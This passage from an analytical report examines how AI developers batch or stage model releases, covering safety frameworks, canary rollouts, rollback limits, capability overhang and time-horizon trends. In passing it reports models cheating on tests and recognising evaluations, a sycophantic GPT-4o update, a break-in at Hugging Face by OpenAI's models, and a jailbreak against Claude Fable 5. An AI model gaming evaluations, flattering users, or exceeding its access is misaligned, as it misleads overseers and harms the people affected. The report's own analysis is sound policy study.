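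The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counted cumulative change by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. It also required a new assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure how much such improvements add to a model's capabilities.

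Current rules handle the problem in different ways:

| Rule | Baseline for a new version | Regular reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Fixed levels of dangerous capability | Deeper checks from time to time, with no set interval |
| Anthropic's policy | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Every three to six months |
| European Commission's code | The existing case that the risks are acceptable | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
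| State of California's law | Left to the developer's framework | None set for public models |

OpenAI's fixed levels should in principle catch gradual change because they are based on how capable a model is, not how much it has improved. The weak point is deciding which updates to test. Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. If OpenAI applied this rule to a long series of fine-tuned models, each based on the last, the models could approach the "High" level without a new assessment.

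Under Anthropic's current policy, the baseline for the extra analysis can rise with each launch, because an analysis in a model's system card counts as public. A series of modest improvements might therefore never require an analysis between Risk Reports. These regular reports limit the gap to about six months, since they cover every deployed model, however small the latest improvement.

The European code in effect counts cumulative change, because many small updates can together undermine the original case for a model's safety. The six-monthly update is a further protection, but a developer can skip it if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The second exception need not leave a gap, because the more capable model needs its own full assessment before release.

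OpenAI's version of the first exception is looser than the code's. Under the European Commission's text, the exception applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the code and California's law, applies the exception if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Under that wording, OpenAI could skip an update for a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable. However, the framework separately requires a new assessment if the company has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined.

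California's law also adds up computing power, but only to determine which models count as frontier models. The threshold is more than 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that began with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and received three updates of 0.04 × 10²⁶ each would become a frontier model with the third update. After that, additional computing does not automatically require another report.

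### Tests built for weaker models

A large jump in capability may also be harder to test because the developer designed its evaluations for weaker models. Epoch AI's formula for predicting benchmark scores shows how this could happen. For example, a benchmark might have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, while a developer's model rises from 145 to 175 on the capability index in six equal steps.

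With incremental release, the scores go from 27% to 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. By the third or fourth release, the developer can see that it will soon need a harder test. If it releases all six improvements together, the score jumps from 27% to 99%. The developer then knows that the new model is much better, but not by how much, because a model at 170 would have scored almost the same. It would have to delay the finished model while it built a harder test, or release the model without one.

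Developers and testers appear to be running out of suitable tests. Many leading models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, and Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that "there is a crisis in benchmarking". Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Karbasi added that high scores across the industry might also mean that companies are training on the test questions.

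But releasing models in small, fairly frequent steps has not kept Anthropic's tests from falling behind. In 2025 the company considered dangerous levels of skill at AI research ruled out if it could show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In February 2026 it reported that the lower of those levels, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, was increasingly difficult to rule out. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but called such assessments more subjective than it would like.

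Some testing difficulties could arise after a small update as well as a large one. Chan told Axios that models are cheating more in tests and learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Testers then have to work out how a model would behave if it did not detect the evaluation.

A batching developer can also avoid much of the difficulty by testing models during training. If it evaluated a checkpoint after each of the six improvements, it would see the same scores as the incremental developer and get the same warning that its benchmark was becoming too easy. OpenAI's framework provides for testing a checkpoint during development if the company expects the model could pose a severe risk before release. The European code allows developers to schedule lighter evaluations by training compute or stage of development. For noticing when a benchmark is becoming too easy, the interval between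 tests matters more than the interval between releases, although a developer that releases each version also learns from outside testers and users which tests it lacks.

Even a recent assessment can become outdated without any change to the model. OpenAI treats any one measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and techniques for using the model. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and published Astra's results on the new versions.

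## Staged rollouts and the limits of rollback

Testing will miss some faults in any release, large or small. A staged rollout can limit the damage by controlling how many users are exposed to those faults. It doesn't depend on batch size, so a developer can use one whether they ship monthly or twice a year.

### From a small group to everyone

The developer compares the canary, the small group that gets the new version first, with everyone who still has the old version. Both groups must be measured over the same period, because if the canary were compared with last week's users, a busy Monday could look like a fault in the new version. If the canary does worse on measures chosen in advance, the developer stops the rollout and returns the group to the old version. Otherwise, the developer gives the new version to a larger group and compares again.

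Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, has automated most of the staged rollout process for its software. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team must specify which measurements show success or failure, how the rollout should widen and what happens if a step fails. A new version goes first to the company's own employees, then to customers on the free plan, then to growing shares of everyone else. If a step fails, the system automatically reverses the release.

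Facebook released its Android app to a longer series of groups. Rossi and colleagues describe how the company sent an alpha version with the newest finished code to several tens of thousands of outside users every day. It also sent about three million people a beta version, built from the code set aside for the next release. The weekly release then went to 20% of the public on a Monday, then to 50% and finally to everyone over three days, and the company checked the app's stability after each increase.

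The alpha version crashed about ten times as often as the version the public received. The beta version's crash rate sometimes spiked, but those spikes did not appear in the public version. The early groups probably kept many faults from reaching the public. However, alpha code was also less finished, and Facebook's own tests would have caught some of its faults anyway. More than a billion people used the company's apps each day, so even the 20% step reached an enormous number of them, and early warning had to come from the alpha and beta groups.

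Facebook needed this caution because it could almost never roll back a phone app, which would have required help from a distributor such as Apple. Instead, developers built in switches that let them turn off a new feature remotely. The switches also let them turn a feature on gradually, for instance by country or phone model. One weekly release could therefore contain many changes that reached users separately.

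Developers mostly can't switch off one change to an AI model while keeping the rest. They can do this for a new tool or instruction, but not for a change made by training. If a batch of six trained changes performs badly in a canary release (a trial with a small share of users), the developer has to hold back all six while it looks for the cause.

### How long a canary has to run

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, so a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 conversations to find. On a service with ten million conversations a day, a canary release to 1% of traffic covers 100,000 a day and would take about three days to reach that number.

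| Canary's share of traffic | Failure once in 10,000 conversations | Once in 100,000 | Once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1% | 7 hours | 3 days | 30 days |
| 10% | 43 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

These times assume that someone recognises the failure when it happens. A crash is obvious, but bad medical advice can look like good advice. If staff and automatic monitors recognise only one case in ten, the 1% canary needs 30 days instead of three.

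With a larger canary, the developer finds a failure sooner, but the harm done by then is no smaller, because 300,000 conversations contain three such failures on average however quickly the conversations accumulate. A small canary limits the harm that follows. If the developer takes a day to understand the first report and stop the rollout, one more failure occurs on average during that day when 1% of users are on the new version, compared with a hundred when everyone is.

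A single failure is weak evidence that a new model is worse if the old one also failed that way. Suppose the old model gives a certain kind of dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations and the new one gives it twice as often. After three days, the 1% canary should contain six such answers, against three if nothing had changed, and chance can easily produce a difference that small. Stopping the rollout at seven or more would halt a model no worse than the old one about 3% of the time and catch the worse model only 39% of the time. After ten days, the expected numbers are 20 and 10. Stopping at 17 or more would then have a similar rate of false alarms and catch the worse model 78% of the time.

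The time needed for canaries therefore also hardly depends on batch size. Six monthly releases with ten-day canaries take 60 days of monitoring, compared with ten days for a single release. A developer could save time by testing several changes at once on different groups of users, but this would miss problems that appear only when the changes are combined. Cloudflare manages with overlapping rollouts, and in one week in spring 2026 it started more than 50 rollouts of a single system, often while the previous one was still spreading. But a broken network produces errors within minutes, while the effects of a subtle change in an AI model may take days to appear.

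OpenAI was not measuring flattery when it tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users. Flattery was probably common even in that small trial, so adding more users would not have helped the company catch the problem.

### Small changes that went everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). CrowdStrike released new versions of its protective software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company did not release in stages the small files that specify which suspicious behaviour the software looks for.

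The update that day added two patterns of behaviour to one such file. One pattern required the software to check a 21st piece of information, but the software supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch had gone unnoticed since February because the company's tests and earlier patterns all accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never tried to read it. CrowdStrike concluded that every new pattern should go to a canary and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step.

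Google had a similar failure in June 2025, described in an incident report that its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google began releasing new code, region by region, for the system that checks requests to its cloud services. The faulty part didn't run during the rollout because only a particular kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June someone entered such a change with some fields left blank. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in every region. Google said its engineers would have caught the fault before it reached customers if they had put the new feature behind a switch and turned it on gradually.

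In November 2025, a gradual database update at Cloudflare caused failures across its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were updating the database's access permissions one part at a time. Every five minutes, another program used the database to produce a file that helps detect automated visitors, then sent the file to every machine in the network. The updated parts of the database returned duplicate entries, which pushed the file over its limit of 200 entries and made the software that carries customers' traffic fail. Whenever the program used a part that was not yet updated, it produced a good file and the network recovered. Because the failures came and went, the engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was back to normal after about three hours.

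All three changes were small, especially CrowdStrike's patterns and Google's policy entry. A small batch gave no protection when it reached everyone within minutes. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and stopped at the first crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

The cases do not show that small changes are more dangerous than large ones, because companies publish long accounts of worldwide outages but not of the thousands of small updates that worked or the faults that a canary caught. Staging also did not always work where the companies used it. CrowdStrike and Google had both rolled out the faulty code gradually, but a canary can reveal a fault only if its users or machines trigger it, and nothing did in those weeks.

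Staged rollouts have to cover anything that can change how an AI product behaves, including the system prompt, tools and settings as well as the model. According to xAI, Grok's failure in July 2025 happened without any new training.

Companies had skipped staging for these changes because speed matters in security. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025 after it rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in popular software. The outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare later decided that near-instant updates are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". By spring 2026 it had extended staged rollouts to most of its configuration changes, and it predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

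### Ways to stage an AI model

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 as a series of increasingly capable versions instead of gradually giving more people access to one model. Anyone could download each version as it came out. The company's timetable, quoted in Zach Stein-Perlman's *Staged release* (2024), lists versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. In May, OpenAI also published text written by all four versions so that researchers could work on detecting such text six months before the largest model was available.

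OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce large amounts of deceptive, biased or abusive text. It later called its decision to release the model gradually "outsized caution" and attributed it to the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come as a sudden breakthrough. The company now expects AGI to arrive through continuous improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history. He argued that the gradual release was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution given what people knew at the time.

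The timetable supports Brundage on the first point. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and studied misuse between them, as it now recommends. It is harder to say whether the steps had to take nine months. If GPT-2 did little harm, that could be because it was never dangerous or because the precautions worked.

Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, lists three things that "staged release" could mean by 2024: initially releasing a weaker version, limiting access to a few users, or withholding some uses, such as fine-tuning and plugins. Releasing a weaker version first splits the capability gain into smaller batches, while the other two reduce exposure without changing the batch size.

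He doubted that any of this mattered much, because few releases in early 2024 advanced the frontier substantially and he saw little need to smooth small jumps. He also thought staging would be unnecessary for a company that tested its models well, left a safety margin, resisted attempts to get round its safeguards and monitored for misuse. But he did not think any company did all of these things very well, and he expected staging to become more important once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively asked companies to first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful supporting software, or to give fuller access only to people they trust or can watch closely.

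By 2026, that condition was close to being met in cybersecurity, and companies began to do roughly what he had suggested. Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and in April gave it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it expanded the programme to about 200 organisations, all of which had to meet its security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The main purpose of Project Glasswing was to let the people responsible for important software find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, rather than to test the model, as a canary release would.

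OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was closer to a canary release. From 26 June, at the US government's request, the company limited the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, puts their number at 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. General release began 13 days later, after the government approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

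Twenty partners produce little evidence about rare failures. If each had held 1,000 conversations a day (an invented figure), the preview would have produced 260,000, slightly too few for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure. OpenAI objected to making such government-controlled access permanent because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

Some restrictions are meant to last, so a staged rollout may never reach 100% of users. OpenAI gives its most sensitive cybersecurity abilities to members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individuals have to pass an identity check that includes a government document. Since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a physical security key or similar hardware, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply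 return to the ordinary level of access.

### What a small group cannot show

Some harms develop too slowly to appear in a canary release. Suppose that a flattering chatbot damages some people's judgement after three months of heavy use. A three-day trial will not show this even with ten million people, because adding users helps detect rare harms but doesn't give slow ones time to appear. The developer could keep a small group on the old version for several months after the full release and compare the two groups. This comparison is easier when releases are infrequent. A developer that ships every month will have replaced the new version twice within the three months, so it won't know which version did the damage.

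Skilled attackers are also likely to be missing from the canary. If a service has 50 of them and each user has a 1% chance of being in the canary, the chance that it includes any of them is only about 40%. An attacker who is included has good reason to wait, because a developer that sees a new trick during the trial can block it before everyone gets access. Developers who limit the trial to vetted partners exclude attackers on purpose.

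Developers may also learn little from trusted users about the version that the public gets. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, while trusted organisations continued to use Claude Mythos, the same model without safeguards. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using either. It reportedly acted because Amazon had found a way round the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended access for all of them. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The trusted organisations could not have discovered the jailbreak in their ordinary work, because their version had no safeguards to bypass.

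A developer also learns little from a canary about people who don't use the product. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software the internet depends on, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that they have faced a deluge of poor bug reports written by AI. The people who send these reports may be happy with the model, so user ratings would not reveal the problem. A canary with 1% of users would also produce only about 1% of the extra reports, which might be too few for the volunteers to notice.

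### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old version, but it does not undo what the new one has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were crashing every time they started and could not stay online long enough to receive the correction. The *CrowdStrike BSOD Workground Guide* (2024), from the same day, describes how to restart each one by hand in Windows' safe mode. It took until 29 July for about 99% of installations of the affected kind to be back online.

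A developer cannot roll back an AI model once people have downloaded the weights. It can stop offering them, but it cannot delete other people's copies or force anyone to install a safer version. In a reply to Stein-Perlman, one reader argued that any staged release of a powerful model therefore has to begin without public weights. A developer that intends to publish the weights can first offer the model on its own servers or, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, publish a weaker version. Batch size matters more for published weights than for a model on the developer's servers, because each step is permanent.

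Even when the weights stay private, others can copy some of what a model can do by training their own model on its answers, which is known as distillation. In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude using almost 29 million exchanges. Withdrawing Claude would not have removed anything from a model already trained on those exchanges. Limited exposure does help against copying on this scale, since the whole 1% canary in the earlier example would need 290 days to produce 29 million conversations.

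Agents are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not recall an email or reverse a payment, and it could not have undone the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. For agents, it may be safer to expand what the model is allowed to do in stages than to expand the number of users in stages. For example, a developer could at first let an agent prepare payments but require a person to send them, so that mistakes can be caught before any money moves.

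Knowledge is just as hard to take back. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software, most of them found with Mythos Preview's help, and the maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism by saying that the usual 90-day period for repairs had not ended, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but outsiders cannot yet check most of the findings as a result.

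Here the people who learned of the flaws wanted to fix them. If attackers had found the flaws with a publicly released model, a rollback would have stopped them from using it to find more, but they could have kept exploiting each flaw until the software's maintainers wrote a fix and users installed it.

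## Overhang and how society adapts to capability jumps

A rollback can't undo everything a new model has done, so it matters a lot how well prepared the rest of society is when the model arrives. One argument against large releases is that a sudden jump in capability leaves schools, security teams and regulators too little time to adjust. This argument relies on the idea of an overhang, capability that exists but has not reached its users and so may arrive all at once.

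### Three kinds of overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that developers could use to train better models but have not yet used. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives the example of a five-year government ban on AI progress. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Capability might then rise very quickly to the level it would have reached without the ban.

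Capability can also go unused in models that are already public. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". People can start using this capability without a new release, for example when someone builds a better product around an existing model.

Batch size alone does not determine how much society has to absorb, and ChatGPT is the best-known example. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 on a model from its GPT-3.5 family, when outside developers could already use other models from that family. OpenAI had trained the new model for conversation and offered it free in a simple chat window. Much of the public discovered language models within weeks, so the technical step was small compared with its effect on the public.

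The last kind of overhang, and the kind that batching creates, is a stock of finished models or improvements that a company holds back. The argument against holding them back is that development continues while a finished model waits, so the stock of unreleased capability grows until the company releases it all at once. On this argument, outsiders have had no chance to prepare because they have used nothing like it before.

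### How the jump grows with the wait

The first two steps are well supported. Delaying a launch doesn't stop a company's researchers from working, and at Anthropic their work has sped up. METR, which had unusual access, examined the company's progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding: capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the rate, a one-year delay builds up as much progress as a two-year delay did before.

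Delaying a launch could slow development a little, because the company earns less and learns less from users. The company may also pause part of its training during the delay, as OpenAI did for two weeks in August 2026.

METR's time horizon can be used to estimate the size of the jump. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

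If the time horizon doubles every D months and a company releases nothing for h months, its next release multiplies the horizon by 2^(h/D). With a doubling time of four months, a year's wait gives a step of 2³, or eightfold. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, the step after a year is about tenfold.

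The same wait between releases used to produce a much smaller jump in capability. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

| Time without a release | Step if the horizon doubles every 210 days | Step if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
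| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the trend continued and nobody released anything for a year, users would go straight from those models to ones that can do ten weeks' work.

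The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by 10%, the time horizon after a year would be between 8 and 13 times as long.

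A tenfold increase in AI time horizon is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Progress on METR's tasks may also exaggerate progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than such estimates predicted. A tenfold jump on the benchmark could therefore correspond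 to a much smaller jump in ordinary work.

Holding models back for a long time does not by itself produce a jump. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every month and releases each one six months later. The horizon of its best internal model is always 3.2 times that of its best public one, but each release still raises the public horizon by only 21%. A jump happens if the developer stops releasing for a while, or if it drops the six-month delay and releases its newest model immediately.

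### Whether everything arrives at once

A company that has built up a stock of unreleased progress can still release it in steps. Suppose it has a year's worth and releases three months' worth every month. Its researchers add another month's worth in the same time, so the stock shrinks by two months' worth per month and is gone after six months. Each step is a 1.8-fold increase instead of a tenfold one. But the public still gets 18 months of progress in six months, so outsiders have to adapt three times as fast as they would have without the delay.

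Rivals can also prevent a jump, because a company's unreleased capabilities surprise society only to the extent that the company is ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model scored about as well as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on a set of PhD-level science questions, according to Wildeford's *GPT-5*. If OpenAI had held the model back for another six months, people would still have had similar capabilities from other companies.

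If every leading company were limited to a few launches a year, the size of the steps the public faced would depend partly on whether the companies staggered their launches. If four equally capable companies each launched every six months and took turns, the public would get a new leading model about every six weeks, with a step of about 1.3 times. Customers who stayed with one company would see steps of 3.2 times. If all four launched in the same week, everyone would face the larger step.

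People also take time to start using new capabilities. OpenAI expects daily life to "feel surprisingly constant" even as models improve quickly, because habits change slowly. This lag gives schools and employers some extra time to adapt, but it protects defenders less, because the people who most want a hazardous capability are likely to try it first.

### How much warning outsiders get

Large steps make the warning time unreliable, though they don't shorten it on average. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous when models can handle tasks of a certain length, and people take the danger seriously once a public model can handle tasks a quarter that long. The developer's best internal model needs two doublings of task length, or 7.2 months, to get from the warning level to the dangerous one.

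With monthly releases, the public sees the warning sign 7 or 8 months before the danger. With yearly releases, there is a 60% chance that a launch falls in the 7.2 months between the warning sign and the danger, in which case outsiders have a full year until the next launch. Otherwise, the first public model to show the warning sign is already dangerous.

| | Monthly releases | Yearly releases |
|---|---|---|
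| Warning time | 7 or 8 months | 12 months (60% chance) or none (40%) |
| Average warning time | 7.2 months | 7.2 months |
| Chance of finishing six months of preparation | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of finishing ten months of preparation | 0% | 60% |

Small steps are better if outsiders can prepare in the time steady progress allows. If they need longer, yearly releases at least give them a chance to prepare. The dangerous model also reaches the public about five and a half months later on average on that schedule, and defenders could use that time if someone told them what was coming.

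A company can give such a warning without releasing the model publicly, by describing it or letting selected defenders use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Independent measurements often come later. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders knew that progress had sped up but not much about how.

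Some effects are hard to foresee even with full information. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports economist Joshua Gans's view that nobody can properly assess the harm from misinformation, disruption to education or the replacement of workers until people use AI in the real world. A school can read that a model writes good essays, but it won't find out how its pupils respond until they have the model.

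### The case for iterative deployment

The same reasoning underlies what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. In its view, a developer should learn from the current model how to make the next one safe. Releasing each model shows the company how people misuse it, gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. OpenAI considers the steady improvement of models an advantage for safety, and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

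This conclusion depends on progress being continuous. OpenAI says people judged the launch of ChatGPT differently depending on how they expected AI to progress. Those who expected a sudden breakthrough, as OpenAI had at the time of GPT-2, thought the launch was bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

If the argument is right, a developer has to release more often as progress speeds up. At the historical rate, a developer could keep each step to one doubling of the time horizon by releasing about every seven months. Now it would have to release about every 3.6 months. Smaller steps would require more frequent releases, and people would have less time to learn from each one.

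OpenAI also accepts limits to the argument. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, particularly if training methods change. It also expects that some models may be too risky to release despite their benefits. It might restrict those models to trusted users or secure settings, or release only the tools and discoveries they produce. In November 2025, OpenAI added that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow development as AI gets closer to improving itself.

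### Small steps that cause no alarm

Gradual progress serves as a warning only if people notice it and respond. The reactions to GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest that they may not notice. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* notes that GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor. Soon after its release in March 2023, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. But when GPT-5 came out, many commentators took it as a sign that progress was stalling.

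But GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Both increases fit the long-term trend. GPT-5 also made large gains on tests that were hard for GPT-4, although Epoch AI warns that any choice of tests is subjective and that it had to use later versions of GPT-4 for some comparisons.

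The main difference was what OpenAI released in between. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. Counting o1 and o3 as one, there were five larger steps from GPT-4o to GPT-5. If they had contributed equally, each would have multiplied the time horizon by about 1.9. The real steps were probably uneven, but GPT-5 was a small change for people who had been using o3, because they had already seen much of the improvement.

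This could mean that incremental release worked, because people had adapted to each step and had no reason for alarm, or that a 25-fold increase passed without the scrutiny it deserved. We can't tell which from the comparison, because other things had changed too. Useful chatbots were new in 2023, but by 2025 other companies had comparable models and people had expected a great deal from GPT-5.

Alarm does not guarantee action either. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies did not pause. A warning also does little good if the people who receive it can't keep up, as with the software maintainers who asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

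OpenAI compares AI to the early internet, which became safe enough for everyday use through an entire field of security software, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams. It wants governments to encourage something similar for AI. A developer's release schedule can give people time to build such defences, but someone still has to fund and build them.

### Pausing research and delaying release

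Much of the debate about overhangs concerns pauses in research. Opponents argue that if a burst of rapid growth follows a pause, the pause could be worse for safety than steady progress. As AI Impacts explains, researchers would then have less time to study the most advanced models, and society would have less time to adapt to each level of capability before the next arrived.

AI Impacts looked for such bursts in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, taken from a 135-entry database and from 21 case studies of its own. It sought cases where an outside event had held back a technology while something the technology depended on, such as engines or materials, kept improving. It found no good example of the predicted pattern.

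The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Few people had spent much money on the problem, so jet engines might have been adopted sooner if the technology had been more important.

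Optical cables looked even more like an overhang, with a pause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend, but the cause was technical. Most new generations of cable had needed one significant change, while this one needed three that worked together. A participant in the forum discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considered the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but noted that no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

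AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines followed. A ban also drives away investors and skilled staff. And if AI companies stopped buying chips to train larger models, chipmakers would have less reason to improve them.

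A reply on the AI Impacts blog objects that many technologies are limited by a lack of research, whereas AI may be limited by a lack of computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts itself considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

These findings are weak evidence about finished models that a company keeps back. After a research pause, developers still need money, staff and time to build better models with the cheaper chips, whereas a company that delays a release already has the better models and has kept its researchers working during the delay.

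Pausing only releases could lead to a much larger jump than pausing all research and training. Suppose that the time horizon would normally grow tenfold in a year, and that cheaper computing accounts for a quarter of the doublings (an invented share). If all research and training stopped for a year, developers could quickly recover at most a step of about 1.8 times by using the cheaper computing. If research continued and only releases stopped, the step would be the full tenfold.

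The land speed record resembles a release delay in one respect. Jet engines existed long before 1963, when a jet car broke the record, but the military had them first, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Even then, breaking the record took several years, whereas a company can give the public access to a finished AI model in a day.

Research pauses and release delays are easy to confuse. Gans (2024) describes the 2023 open letter as advocating "a pause on AI adoption", although the letter asked companies to stop training more powerful models and let people keep using the existing ones. Anyone who opposes a research pause because of overhang has even more reason to worry about long release delays, since the company's own capabilities keep growing during a delay. For the same reason, supporters of a research pause need not support release delays.

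### An economic model of cautious adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast society should adopt a technology whose harms are uncertain. In their model, many sectors can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one that may turn out to cause a disaster. Society learns about this risk over time, and the longer it goes without a disaster, the more likely the new technology is to be safe.

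An example with invented figures shows how this learning works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each month. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 12% after six months without a disaster, 7% after a year, and 2% after two years.

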